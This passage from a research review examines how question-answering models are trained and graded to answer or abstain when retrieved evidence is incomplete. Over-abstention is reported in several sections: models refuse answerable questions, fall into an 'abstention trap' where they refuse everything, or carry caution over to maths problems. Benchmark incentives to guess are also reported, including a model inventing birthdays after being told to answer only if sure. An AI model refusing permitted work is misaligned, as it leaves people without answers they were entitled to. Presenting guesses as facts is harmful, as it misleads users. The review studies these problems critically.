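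On CommonsenseQA with retrieved contexts, the difference is small enough to be chance. The other eleven differences in the table pass the usual threshold of p < 0.05, but with twelve comparisons, one or two could pass by luck. A strict correction would require p below about 0.004. The StrategyQA gains with retrieved contexts and gold paragraphs would meet that standard, as would the ARC-DA gain with retrieved contexts. The IIRC gain and the losses on gold contexts would not.

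The p-values also account only for the choice of test questions. The main results all come from training each model once, and training again with the examples in a different random order could have changed the scores somewhat.

### Incomplete evidence or extra practice

Adding RATD changed several things about the training at once. The model saw incomplete evidence together with correct answers, but it also got more practice on seven sets of questions that the 79-task model had already seen with other contexts or with none. It also became more familiar with the format of the retriever's output and saw less of its other tasks. Hartill and colleagues attribute the improvement to reasoning strategies learned from contexts like those in the test.

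Some of the results point to extra practice instead. The RATD model also scored higher when given only the question, by 2.3 points on StrategyQA and 2.9 on CommonsenseQA, and weighing partial evidence cannot explain those gains. With retrieved contexts, its advantage on CommonsenseQA was smaller, at 1.2 points. Its advantage on StrategyQA was larger, at 3.9 points with the "yes or no" prompt, but most of that may be the same general improvement. The exact split is uncertain because Hartill and colleagues report no question-only scores with the prompt, and the 79-task model may also have lost some points in the question-only test by answering in the wrong form.

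The pattern is similar on ARC-DA, where RATD added 2.3 points with gold contexts and 2.8 with retrieved ones. If RATD mainly taught the model to cope with missing evidence, the difference should be larger. One of the RATD datasets consists of school science questions, so more practice with science is a plausible explanation for the gains.

The results on IIRC fit Hartill and colleagues' account better. The RATD model improved with retrieved contexts and got worse with gold ones, as one would expect if it had adapted to imperfect evidence and become somewhat worse at using clean evidence as a result. But Hartill and colleagues also looked through the retrieved contexts and found that many were complete, so even this improvement may have little to do with partial evidence.

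StrategyQA is a clearer case, because even its gold paragraphs often make an answer only plausible. The 79-task model scored 51.6% with or without those paragraphs, while the RATD model rose from 53.9% to 55.8% with them. Hartill and colleagues think the 79-task model had mostly learned strict deduction, which is of little use on such questions.

The format of the context seems to matter at least as much as its completeness. Both models scored over 70% on StrategyQA when the evidence came as a short summary of facts. Hartill and colleagues suggest this is because the training data included a yes/no dataset with similarly short contexts. The RATD model also did better with retrieved fragments (58.9%) than with the gold paragraphs people had selected for the same questions (55.8%). The retrieved fragments are unlikely to contain better evidence than the gold paragraphs, so familiarity with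 the format is probably part of the reason.

An ablation removes one ingredient of a method to measure its effect. Hartill and colleagues report none that separates the effect of incomplete evidence from that of extra data. Two of their ablations involve RATD. One leaves out the RATD examples made from MuSiQue and the other filters them, and both concern memorised answers. The rest test how the model learns arithmetic. The thesis reports the same comparisons and adds none that separates the two effects.

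Such a test would be fairly simple. A third model could train on the same seven question sets for the same number of steps, using only complete contexts of the same length and format. If it matched the RATD model on retrieved test contexts, training on incomplete evidence would have contributed nothing. A fourth model could train on contexts retrieved for other questions, to show how much of the gain comes merely from exposure to long, untidy text. Hartill and colleagues had most of what they needed to train both, including gold passages for several of the datasets and a model that scores how complete a context is.

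### Adding explanations from a larger model

Later in 2023, Hartill, Benavides-Prado and colleagues gave the small model a second source of evidence in *Answering Unseen Questions With Smaller Language Models*. They had a larger language model write a rationale, an explanation of one to three sentences, for each question and combined it with the retrieved passages. They compared two larger models, StableVicuna with 13 billion parameters and BLOOM with 176 billion.

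One StrategyQA question is "Would a dog respond to bell before Grey seal?" StableVicuna generated the rationale that people have bred dogs to respond to commands, whereas grey seals are wild, so the dog would respond first. BLOOM generated the false rationale that grey seals are more closely related to dogs than to other seals. The researchers cut off the larger model's final answer before passing on the rationale, but the rationale itself often contains the answer, as StableVicuna's does here.

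They also trained new versions of the small model on additional examples with human-written rationales, with and without RATD. The best version, which had both, scored far higher than the original RATD model on two of the datasets:

| Model | Context | CommonsenseQA | ARC-DA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original RATD model | Retrieved | 63.6 | 31.6 |
| New RATD model | Retrieved | 65.0 | 35.6 |
| New RATD model | Rationale | 73.1 | 50.2 |
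| New RATD model | Rationale and retrieved, joined | 72.6 | 53.0 |
| New RATD model | Rationale and retrieved, selected by score | 72.7 | 52.1 |
| StableVicuna | None, answering directly | 70.8 | 56.8 |

Nearly all of the improvement in the main results, from 63.6 to 72.7 on CommonsenseQA and from 31.6 to 52.1 on ARC-DA, comes from the rationales. With retrieved passages alone, the new model gained only 1.4 points on CommonsenseQA and 4.0 on ARC-DA, and with rationales alone it did about as well as with both. On ARC-DA, StableVicuna scored higher than the new model when it answered the questions itself. These gains therefore mostly show the value of better evidence, and a rationale that contains the answer is not really incomplete evidence, though it may be false.

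Scores on the other datasets improved less. They rose from 58.9 to 61.7 on StrategyQA and from 25.5 to 27.3 on IIRC, and stayed almost level at 22.0 on MuSiQue. Rationales are of little use for MuSiQue's long chains of facts, where the new model scored 13.8 with a rationale as its only context, compared with 21.5 with retrieved passages.

Comparing the two RATD models also gives a rough idea of how much scores can change for other reasons. Both used the same retrieved contexts and RATD examples, yet the new one scored 1.6 points lower on StrategyQA, 1.4 higher on CommonsenseQA and 4.0 higher on ARC-DA. Several of the differences in the first experiment are no bigger than these.

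To isolate the effect of RATD, Hartill, Benavides-Prado and colleagues compared the new models with and without it. They report only the mean over five datasets, including MuSiQue:

| Context | Without RATD | With RATD | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | 38.1 | 41.0 | +2.9 |
| StableVicuna rationale | 44.5 | 45.3 | +0.8 |
| StableVicuna rationale and retrieved, joined | 42.7 | 47.2 | +4.5 |
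| StableVicuna rationale and retrieved, selected by score | 45.5 | 47.2 | +1.7 |
| BLOOM rationale | 39.5 | 40.3 | +0.8 |
| BLOOM rationale and retrieved, joined | 43.2 | 43.7 | +0.5 |
| BLOOM rationale and retrieved, selected by score | 42.9 | 44.4 | +1.5 |

The StableVicuna results are the best evidence that RATD does more than provide extra practice. General practice should help with every kind of context, but RATD added only 0.8 points when the context was a short rationale and 4.5 when the rationale was followed by retrieved passages. Adding those passages lowered the model's mean score from 44.5 to 42.7 without RATD and raised it from 45.3 to 47.2 with RATD. The 4.5-point difference is statistically significant, but it doesn't show that training on incomplete evidence caused the gain, because experience with long contexts in the retriever's format could produce the same pattern.

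Improving the context had much of the same effect without RATD. In the "selected by score" rows, a separate model scores whether each context is true and sufficient, and the system keeps the rationale, the retrieved passages or both, depending on their scores. Selection raised the mean without RATD from 42.7 to 45.5, and the remaining 1.7-point gap to the RATD model is not significant. Selection did not change the mean for the RATD model, partly because few contexts scored high enough to be kept on their own, so the system joined the rationale and the passages for about 81% of the questions.

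With BLOOM's rationales, RATD's advantage on joined contexts falls from 4.5 points to 0.5. These rationales were worse and more often false, and retrieved passages improved on them by a similar amount whether or not the model had trained with RATD. The model may have learned from RATD to keep using a good explanation when less useful text surrounds it. That would be skill at ignoring irrelevant passages, and only a weak sign that the model had learned to weigh partial evidence.

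## The case for answering only when the evidence is sufficient

Even if RATD worked perfectly, users would see only the model's answers, not how likely each one was to be right. If a hundred answers each have a 75% chance of being right, about 25 will be wrong, and users who don't already know the answers usually can't tell which. Retrieval may make this worse, because people assume that a system that has just searched Wikipedia found its answer there.

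The second school, which includes Sato and colleagues, concludes that a model should answer only what its context supports and otherwise abstain. By this standard, even a correct guess counts as a failure, because nobody can trace it to a passage and the same habit of guessing will produce wrong answers to other questions. An abstention at least shows that someone needs to look further. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *TruthRL* that in law and medicine a misleading answer can do far more harm than an abstention.

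### From reading tests to refusal tuning

Early reading tests gave models no reason to abstain. In the first version of SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, every question came with a paragraph that contained its answer. A model could choose the phrase that best matched the question without checking whether the paragraph supported it. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) therefore added 53,775 questions that the paragraph does not answer, though it contains a plausible wrong answer of the right type. One paragraph mentions an unnamed 1937 treaty on whaling and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A careless reader asked for the name of the treaty might answer "Bald Eagle Protection Act".

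The best model's F1 score fell from 85.8 on the old test to 66.3 on the new one, SQuAD 2.0. People scored 89.5, and a program that always abstained would have scored 48.9. About half of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions exactly matched a phrase in the passage that looked like a plausible answer. Models did much better when a program had created the unanswerable questions, for instance by pairing a question with another paragraph from the same article. Training data for abstention therefore needs contexts that look as if they might contain the answer.

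Refusal tuning shifted attention from whether a paragraph supports an answer to whether the model knows it. In *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), the model first tries to answer every training question. The researchers then add "I am sure" to the correct answer if the model got it right, or "I am unsure" if it did not, and fine-tune the model on the result. A model trained this way still gives an answer when it is unsure, but in a variant of the method, the expression of doubt replaces the answer.

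Later work, including that of Joren and colleagues and *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025), applies the idea to models that read retrieved passages. But a model may have already learned an answer that its context does not support, so labels based on what it has learned do not teach it to recognise sufficient evidence.

### Four contexts for one question

Sato and colleagues' method, Evidence Sufficiency Boundary Training, gives each question four contexts, C0 to C3, so that only the evidence changes. The table illustrates this with invented contexts for the MuSiQue question about who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*.

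| Level | Context | Evidence | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | A paragraph on the history of educational video games | Unsupported | Abstain |
| C1 | A sentence saying that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series | Partial | Abstain |
| C2 | The same sentence, and one naming Walt Disney as the first voice of Mickey Mouse | Just sufficient | "Walt Disney" |
| C3 | Both sentences, and a paragraph about the game's publisher | Sufficient, with extra text | "Walt Disney" |

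The boundary between insufficient and sufficient evidence lies between C1 and C2, which differ by a single fact. Every question appears twice with abstention as the target and twice with an answer as the target, so the model cannot succeed by learning which questions tend to be unanswerable.

The training set has 2,400 questions, drawn equally from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, another multi-hop dataset. A program discards a question's contexts if C0 or C1 leaks the answer, if C2 fails to support it or if C3 changes it. The first check may remove some of the most useful partial evidence. For example, if the question is where Bob was born, a strict filter would reject "Bob's mother was born in New York" as C1 because it contains the likely answer. If the remaining partial contexts seldom suggest the right answer, a model that abstains on them gives up fewer correct answers than it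 would by abstaining on the contexts that a real retriever returns.

### The score and the loss terms

For each context, the method compares the probability of answering with the probability of abstaining:

sᵢ = ln P(answer | q, cᵢ) − ln P(abstain | q, cᵢ).

In the simplest version, the first probability covers only the answer's first token. A positive score means answering is more likely than abstaining. At a score of 0.7, for example, it is about twice as likely.

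The training loss is a weighted sum of five terms. The constants m₁, m₂ and m₃ are safety margins, and δ is the largest drop in score that the loss does not penalise.

| Term | Formula | What it penalises |
|---|---|---|
| Level | −ln P(abstain) at C0 and C1, −ln P(answer) at C2 and C3 | Any output other than the target |
| Pre-boundary | max(0, s₀ + m₁) + max(0, s₁ + m₁) | Answering, or nearly answering, too early |
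| Flip | max(0, s₁ + m₂) + max(0, m₂ − s₂) | An unclear switch between C1 and C2 |
| Stability | max(0, s₂ − s₃ − δ) | Losing confidence when C3 adds more text |
| Recall | max(0, m₃ − s) for an ordinary answerable question | Drifting towards abstention in general |

Suppose that a partly trained model has scores of −2, 0.7, 1.5 and 0.4 on the four Mickey Mouse contexts, that every margin is 1 and that δ is 0.5. At C0 the model favors abstaining by more than the margin, so the pre-boundary term is zero. At C1 it is more likely to answer than abstain, perhaps because it learned in earlier training who voiced Mickey Mouse. The pre-boundary term adds a penalty of 0.7 + 1 = 1.7, and the flip term adds another 1.7. The score at C2 exceeds the margin. Between C2 and C3 the score drops by 1.1, which is 0.6 more than δ allows, so the stability term adds 0.6. Most of the penalty therefore comes from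 C1, where it remains above zero until abstaining is about 2.7 times as likely as answering.

The level term alone would teach the same policy if training could fully minimize it, because abstention is the target for every context like C1. In practice, the level term can leave neighbouring contexts with similar scores, so Sato and colleagues add the other terms. They report no ablation that removes the terms one at a time, so it is unclear which terms matter.

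### Results on a small model

Sato and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, in four ways on the same questions. One baseline trains only on the answers at C2 and C3. A second adapts R-Tuning by labelling each context "sure" or "unsure". The third is a token-level method based on SEAL, which lets the model produce a special "reject" token. According to *PRISM* (2026), SEAL's loss includes a term that discourages unnecessary rejection, and SEAL also penalises wordings that make the reject token likely when the system writes an answer.

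| Measure | Boundary training | Answers only | Token-level | Question-level refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstained at C0 and C1 | 93.4% | 0% | 92.5% | 90.4% |
| Answered at C2 | 83.3% | 100% | 93.0% | 57.0% |
| Still answered at C3, without a large drop in score | 71.9% | 65.8% | 90.4% | 45.6% |
| First answered at C2 (flip accuracy) | 80.7% | 0% | 78.1% | 41.2% |
| F1 on ordinary answerable questions | 58.4 | 66.0 | 59.0 | 54.4 |
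| Abstained on those questions | 23.4% | 0% | 23.6% | 24.7% |
| Unsupported answers on separate unanswerable sets | 9.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% | 16.3% |

The model that never trained on insufficient contexts gave unsupported answers to 77.8% of the separate unanswerable questions, against 9.5% to 16.3% for the three that did. Boundary training's lead over the token-level method was much smaller, at 2.6 points of flip accuracy and 0.6 points on the unanswerable questions. The token-level method was better at C2 and C3 and slightly better on F1. With one training run per method and automatic grading, these results support training on insufficient contexts but are weak evidence on whether the extra loss terms help. The unanswerable sets also come from the same three datasets as the training questions, so they are not a demanding test.

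*Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026) supports the same conclusion with three types of model and three training runs. The study trained models on supported, conflicting and unsupported versions of each question. The models learned to abstain when retrieval had missed the evidence, with no statistically detectable loss of accuracy on supported questions. Control experiments showed that neither the extra examples nor a general tendency to refuse explained the results. However, the experiments did not test whether models can judge partial evidence.

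Training on answers alone gives the highest F1 for two reasons. Abstention is never a target, so training pushes its probability towards zero whatever the context contains. And when every test question is answerable, abstaining scores zero, so guessing instead can't lower F1 and sometimes raises it.

A rough calculation shows how much the abstentions lowered the score. Boundary training earned its 58.4 points on the 76.6% of questions that it answered, so its average F1 on those was about 76. If the answers-only model did equally well on the same questions, it earned its other 7.6 points on the remaining 23.4%, where its average F1 was about 32. The abstentions would then have fallen mostly on hard questions, but answering those questions would still have earned about a third of the available points. The answers-only model's higher score comes with more unsupported answers, 24.8% on these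 answerable questions compared with 8.3% for boundary training.

### Rewarding abstention

Reinforcement learning can serve the same purpose. The model writes several responses to each question, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the responses with higher rewards more likely.

In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built their training data with five retrievers, including BM25, a retriever that returns random passages and another that returns the gold passages. For each retriever, they randomly split the questions in half. For one half, they ensured that the context included the gold passages, replacing the lowest-ranked results where necessary. For the other, they replaced any gold passages with distracting ones. Most contexts therefore contain passages that a real search might return. A model trained on simpler contexts, which held either gold passages alone or distractors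 alone, abstained on 59.8% of unanswerable HotpotQA questions, compared with 66.2% for the full method.

A response earns 0.5 for following the required format and another 1 for correctly judging whether the context is sufficient. If it is, the response can also earn a content reward for quoting the right evidence and giving the right answer. A wrong judgement leaves it with 0.5. Let p be the chance that the context is sufficient, and R the content reward that the model can expect if it is. Then

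reward for answering = 0.5 + p(1 + R), and reward for abstaining = 0.5 + (1 − p),

so answering pays when p > 1/(2 + R). With R = 1, the model does best to answer whenever sufficiency has a better than one-in-three chance. The reward thus leans towards answering.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on HotpotQA and on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers. They counted a question as answerable if the retriever found its gold passages. All rows below use Qwen3-4B. ARENA's reward does not account for missing evidence. Trust-Align uses pairs of better and worse responses to teach a model to answer only from the retrieved documents.

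| Method | QASPER: right when answerable | QASPER: abstained when not | HotpotQA: right when answerable | HotpotQA: abstained when not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three examples in the prompt | 78.8% | 42.2% | 89.5% | 60.8% |
| Fine-tuning on GRACE's data | 62.3% | 67.3% | 84.1% | 44.1% |
| ARENA | 73.5% | 20.7% | 90.5% | 38.7% |
| Trust-Align | 36.8% | 61.0% | 11.5% | 96.6% |
| GRACE | 74.3% | 74.9% | 91.6% | 66.2% |

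GRACE has the best balance on both datasets. Its advantage over putting examples in the prompt is large on QASPER, but on HotpotQA it amounts to 11 more abstentions on 204 unanswerable questions. GRACE's advantage also depends on the model. With Llama 3.1 8B, it abstained on 44.6% of the unanswerable HotpotQA questions, compared with 50.5% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

TruthRL has a simpler reward: 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If p is now the chance of being right, answering has an expected reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so it pays when p is above 50%. This departs from the strict view, because a correct guess earns as much as a supported answer. If abstaining earns b instead of 0, the threshold becomes (1 + b)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values with Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions with retrieved material:

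| Reward for abstaining | Chance of being right above which answering pays | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

Before this training, the model answered 48.8% of the questions correctly and 43.5% wrongly. With a reward of 0 for abstaining, correct answers rose to 56.6%. Giving wrong answers and abstentions the same reward of −1 removes any reason to abstain, and it almost eliminated abstention. Averaged over four datasets, the model trained this way got 52.2% right and 47.7% wrong, compared with 44.4% and 18.8% for TruthRL, which is almost four additional wrong answers for each additional right one.

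Rewards of this kind do not always work. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) reports inconclusive results with reinforcement learning and suggests that one likely difficulty is that training compares the responses to a question with one another. If none of them is an abstention, changing the reward for answering changes all their scores equally, so the model learns nothing from the change. If the responses are all either wrong answers or abstentions, the abstentions always score higher, and the model can learn to abstain too often. *KARL* (2026) calls this an "abstention trap", and in one of its training runs the model soon abstained on every question.

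*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) also rewards a model for explaining why it abstains. On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" earns a reward of 0.3, and correctly naming the missing information earns another 0.7. After training, a 3-billion-parameter model refused 68.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 9.4%, and correctly named what was missing for 55.1%. This addresses Zhang and Sun's complaint that a bare refusal leaves the user with nothing to act on. But the reinforcement learning used math problems, such as one that asks for x² + y without defining y. Noticing an undefined variable is probably easier than noticing that a set of passages lacks one fact needed for the answer.

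### Over-abstention

The main objection to this training is that models learn to abstain too much. Sato and colleagues' question-level refusal baseline answered in only 57.0% of cases where the context had just become sufficient. On HotpotQA, the Trust-Align model in Zhao and colleagues' comparison got 11.5% of the answerable questions right. Caution can also spread to unrelated tasks. After Wei and colleagues trained a model with R-Tuning on factual questions, it abstained on 91.3% of school mathematics problems. The original model had solved 83.0% of them.

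Unnecessary abstention also has causes other than abstention training. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, abstained on about 26% of questions despite having enough information.

Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, explain how rewards can produce over-abstention. They train a searcher together with an answering model, which earns 1 for abstaining on insufficient evidence or for answering correctly from sufficient evidence. Abstaining is the easier way to earn this reward, because an answer must also be correct. If p is the chance that the evidence is sufficient and a is the chance of then answering correctly, answering has the higher expected reward only when pa > 1 − p, or p > 1/(1 + a). A model that gets half of its answers right from sufficient evidence earns more on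 average by abstaining unless p is above two thirds.

Park and colleagues' remedy is to add irrelevant or weakly related passages to sufficient contexts and keep rewarding the correct answer. Without such examples, a model can do well by answering only when the evidence is clean and easy to use. They prove, for a simplified model with a single difficulty threshold, that enough of these noisy examples make it worthwhile to answer from harder evidence too. In their experiments, removing the examples lowered the average score on seven datasets from 47.2 to 44.6. Abstention was switched off for this test, so the drop reflects poorer answers as well as excessive caution during training.

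However, the reward may encourage the unsupported answers that the second school wants to prevent. To save computation, Park and colleagues mainly treat evidence as sufficient if a document contains the text of the correct answer. By that test, "Bob's mother was born in New York" is sufficient evidence that Bob was born there.

Penalizing wrong refusals directly also helps. Liang and colleagues subtract 1 when the model says "I don't know" to an answerable question. The trained model wrongly refused 36.2% of answerable questions without the penalty and 20.4% with it, close to the 18.8% before training. Correct refusals also fell, from 82.4% to 68.1%, so some of the gain came from abstaining less in general.

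Accurate labels also matter. Yin (2026), in *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to judge whether evidence supports a causal claim. Its correct refusals rose from 25% to 100% on 40 unsupported claims, and it wrongly refused only 1.1% of 281 sound ones. A copy trained on shuffled labels wrongly refused 91.1% of the sound claims. Training a model to refuse therefore need not make it refuse too often, at least on that task. In retrieval data, removing the gold passages can also create wrong labels, because another passage may still contain the answer.

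### Right answers withheld

Even a model that never over-abstains gives up some right answers under this view. At C1 in the Mickey Mouse example, the context identifies the character, and a model may well have learned in training that Walt Disney was his first voice. It could combine the two and answer correctly, but the target is still abstention. The model would also have to abstain on the teenagers question, even though the retrieved sentence and common sense strongly favour "no".

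*DeclineCraft* (2026) accepts answers from a model's own knowledge as well as from retrieved documents, so its results give an idea of how much accuracy is lost when a model is trained to answer only from sufficient evidence. Trust-Align lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 49.1% to 22.7%, and a 7-billion-parameter model's from 57.9% to 24.5%. After Trust-Align, the smaller model abstained on 395 answerable questions, 43.2% of which the original version had answered correctly. The larger model abstained on 401 answerable questions, 52.4% of which its original version had answered correctly.

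Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm wrong answers do. For the smaller model, answering all 395 questions would be worthwhile only if a wrong answer did less than about 0.76 times as much harm as a right answer did good (43.2 divided by 56.8). That is probably the case in a pub quiz, but it is not the case in a pharmacy.

Some methods let the model answer while flagging its uncertainty. R-Tuning can add "I am unsure", and GRACE allows a best guess with a warning that the retrieved evidence is insufficient. At C1, such a system could answer "Walt Disney, though the retrieved passages do not name the voice actor". This addresses the original complaint that users cannot tell a supported answer from a guess, so the model needs to abstain only where people would ignore the warning. But Zhao and colleagues do not score these guesses, so GRACE's training does not directly reward correct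 ones.

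## The case for estimating the chance of being right before answering

A warning that the retrieved passages do not name the voice actor tells a user that "Walt Disney" is partly a guess, but not whether it is a good guess. The third school holds that the system should estimate its chance of being right, and that a separate rule should decide whether it answers. That rule can be changed for different uses without retraining the system.

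This view treats sufficiency as a matter of degree. Joren and colleagues found that leading models still answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the context was insufficient, so a yes-or-no label hides large differences. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, add that sufficiency depends on the model. Given the same medical evidence, Alibaba's small Qwen3.5-4B found the right diagnosis 44% of the time on average, while Moonshot's much larger Kimi K2.6 found it 71% of the time. They therefore measure a context's sufficiency by how often a particular model answers correctly from it, whether or not the model also uses its parametric knowledge.

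### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c points, where c now stands for a penalty and not a context. If the chance of being right is p, answering has an expected score of

p − c(1 − p),

which is above zero when p > c/(1 + c).

| Penalty c | Answer if p is above | Expected score of a 75% answer | Expected score of a 60% answer |
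|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 75% | 0 | −0.60 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.50 | −3.00 |

If abstaining scores zero, an answer with a 75% chance of being right is worth giving as long as the penalty for a wrong answer is less than three times the reward for a right one. At exactly three times, answering and abstaining have the same expected score.

Under this rule, partial evidence can be useful even if it doesn't change the most probable answer. With a penalty of 2, the threshold is 67%, so a passage that raises the probability of "yes" from 60% to 75%, as in the earlier example, leads the model to answer instead of abstaining.

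The rule needs well-calibrated estimates, meaning that answers given with 75% confidence are right about 75% of the time. With a penalty of 3, a system that reports 90% confidence but is right only 60% of the time would keep answering and lose an average of 0.6 points per question.

### Grading without a penalty

Most tests of language models don't penalize wrong answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular tests in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and found that nine mark each response right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Even a random guess at a person's birthday is right about once in 365 tries. When Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different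 wrong dates in three attempts.

If two models have the same knowledge, but one abstains when unsure and the other guesses, the one that guesses will rank higher on those nine tests. Developers who compete on these rankings therefore have a reason to train models that guess. Retrieval does not remove this incentive, because a guess still cannot lower the score when a search fails.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. This is the rule above solved for the penalty, so thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. The paper gives the second penalty as 2, which does not match its formula. Stating the penalty lets a single model do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it answers. If the penalty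 is unstated, a low one favors models that answer often and a high one favors models that often abstain. Kalai and colleagues want established tests to state thresholds and penalties this way, since adding a few tests that penalize guessing would do little against the many that reward it.

The argument shows what a model would do if it maximised its test score, but not how much of the guessing in real models comes from grading. Training experiments suggest that rewards strongly affect how models behave. Wei and colleagues almost eliminated abstention by giving it the same reward as a wrong answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. But these experiments applied rewards directly to the model, whereas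 rankings affect it only through developers' choices.

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, penalises wrong answers. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. The test also has a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partly right answers and abstentions. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at medium effort, and Gemini 4 Argon, at high effort, had the lowest rates, about 4% each. The rate can change quickly from one model to the next. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured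 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

A model can guess often by this measure and still be right most of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best main score, 67, and answered 79% of the questions correctly, which implies that about 12% of its responses were wrong. Those wrong answers made up roughly 57% of the responses that were not right, yet about 87% of the answers it gave were right, leaving aside partly right ones. The much smaller LFM3-1.7B had one of the lowest rates, 8%, which a model with little knowledge can achieve by abstaining a lot.

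All these figures come from models answering from parametric knowledge, so they may not predict what the same models do with an incomplete context. In Joren and colleagues' tests, the older Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question when given no passages, but on only 18.6% of them when given passages.

### A sufficiency label combined with self-rated confidence

Models can answer some questions correctly from partial evidence. The simplest use of a sufficiency classifier, abstaining whenever it labels a context insufficient, would discard all of those answers. Joren and colleagues instead use the label as one of two signals. The label comes from FLAMe, a 24-billion-parameter model that takes less compute to run than the Gemini classifier they used to study datasets.

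The other signal is the answering model's own confidence. For the open model Gemma 27B, the researchers sample 20 answers per question and ask the model five times whether an answer is correct. That many queries would be too expensive with Gemini or GPT models, so they ask those models once for their two most likely answers and a probability for each.

A logistic regression combines the signals. If s is 1 for a sufficient context and 0 otherwise, and r is the self-rated confidence, the estimated chance of being right is

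1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁s + w₂r)),

where the weights w₀, w₁ and w₂ come from questions with known answers. The system abstains if the estimate is below a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of questions that the system answers, and should raise the share of those answers that are right. The answering model itself does not change, so the method works even with models that only their makers can retrain.

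On HotpotQA, adding the label to self-rated confidence raised the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers by more than 5% at about 70% coverage. Gemma 27B gained more than 10%, at the low coverage where its accuracy was highest. But on MuSiQue, the regression gave the label a weight of zero for Gemma. Gemma answered only 18.4% of those questions correctly, and Joren and colleagues think its self-rated confidence was already enough to predict most of the errors.

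How they computed the label may also have hurt results on MuSiQue. FLAMe accepts only short inputs, so they split each context into pieces of 1,600 tokens and called the context sufficient if any single piece was. A multi-hop question may need one fact from the first piece and another from the third. Neither piece is then sufficient alone, and the context is wrongly labeled insufficient.

### How SuffiCE trains a model to predict its own success

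A label of 0 or 1 cannot distinguish a context that lacks one easily guessed fact from a context that lacks everything. Li and colleagues propose SuffiCE (Sufficiency Confidence Estimation), which trains a model to predict how often it will be right with the evidence it has.

The first step is to build several evidence states for each question. An evidence state x is the question together with a subset of the available evidence. For three-hop MuSiQue questions, the subsets range from nothing to all three supporting paragraphs. Every state except the empty one contains exactly three paragraphs, with irrelevant ones added where needed, so a model cannot judge the evidence by its length. The other two datasets consist of medical cases. MIMIC has real emergency admissions, where the model chooses among four abdominal diseases, and MedQA has cases based on the US medical licensing exam, where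 the model names the disease without a list of options. Each medical state contains the patient's history and some subset of the physical examination, scans and other tests.

For each state, the unmodified model then answers ten times, and a program or a second model grades the answers. The share of right answers, p̂(x), estimates the true success rate p(x). Any right answer counts as a success, including one the model recalled or guessed.

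In the last stage, a copy of the model learns to predict p̂(x) without answering. The prompt offers two replies, A for answering now and S for seeking more information. Li and colleagues do not let the model write a reply. They read off the probabilities it assigns to the two letters and calculate its confidence as

f(x) = P(A) / (P(A) + P(S)).

If the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and S a probability of 0.2, for instance, its confidence is 75%. The training loss is

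L(x) = −p̂(x) ln f(x) − (1 − p̂(x)) ln(1 − f(x)).

The average loss is lowest when f(x) equals the true success rate, for the same reason that the RATD loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the data. If the model gets one answer in ten right from some state, a confidence of 10% gives an average loss of 0.33, while a confidence of 70% gives 1.12.

The trained model needs only one pass over the question and evidence to produce an estimate, whereas the sampling method that Joren and colleagues used with Gemma must first generate 20 answers.

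### Why calibration alone is not enough

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still ignore the evidence when it estimates its confidence. For example, a model might answer a question correctly 10% of the time from partial evidence and 90% of the time from full evidence. If the two cases are equally common and it reports 50% confidence in both, it is perfectly calibrated, because it is right half the time overall. But no confidence threshold can then make it answer when it has full evidence and abstain when it has partial evidence.

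Li and colleagues make this precise by splitting the error in two. For a question with m evidence states,

average of (f − p)² = (f̄ − p̄)² + (1/2m²) Σ [(fₜ − fₛ) − (pₜ − pₛ)]²,

where f̄ and p̄ are averages over the states and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of states s and t. The first term measures whether the model knows how hard the question is overall. The second measures whether its confidence changes by as much as its success rate when the evidence changes. In the example, the first term is zero and the second is (0.8² + 0.8²)/8 = 0.16, so all of the error comes from ignoring the evidence.

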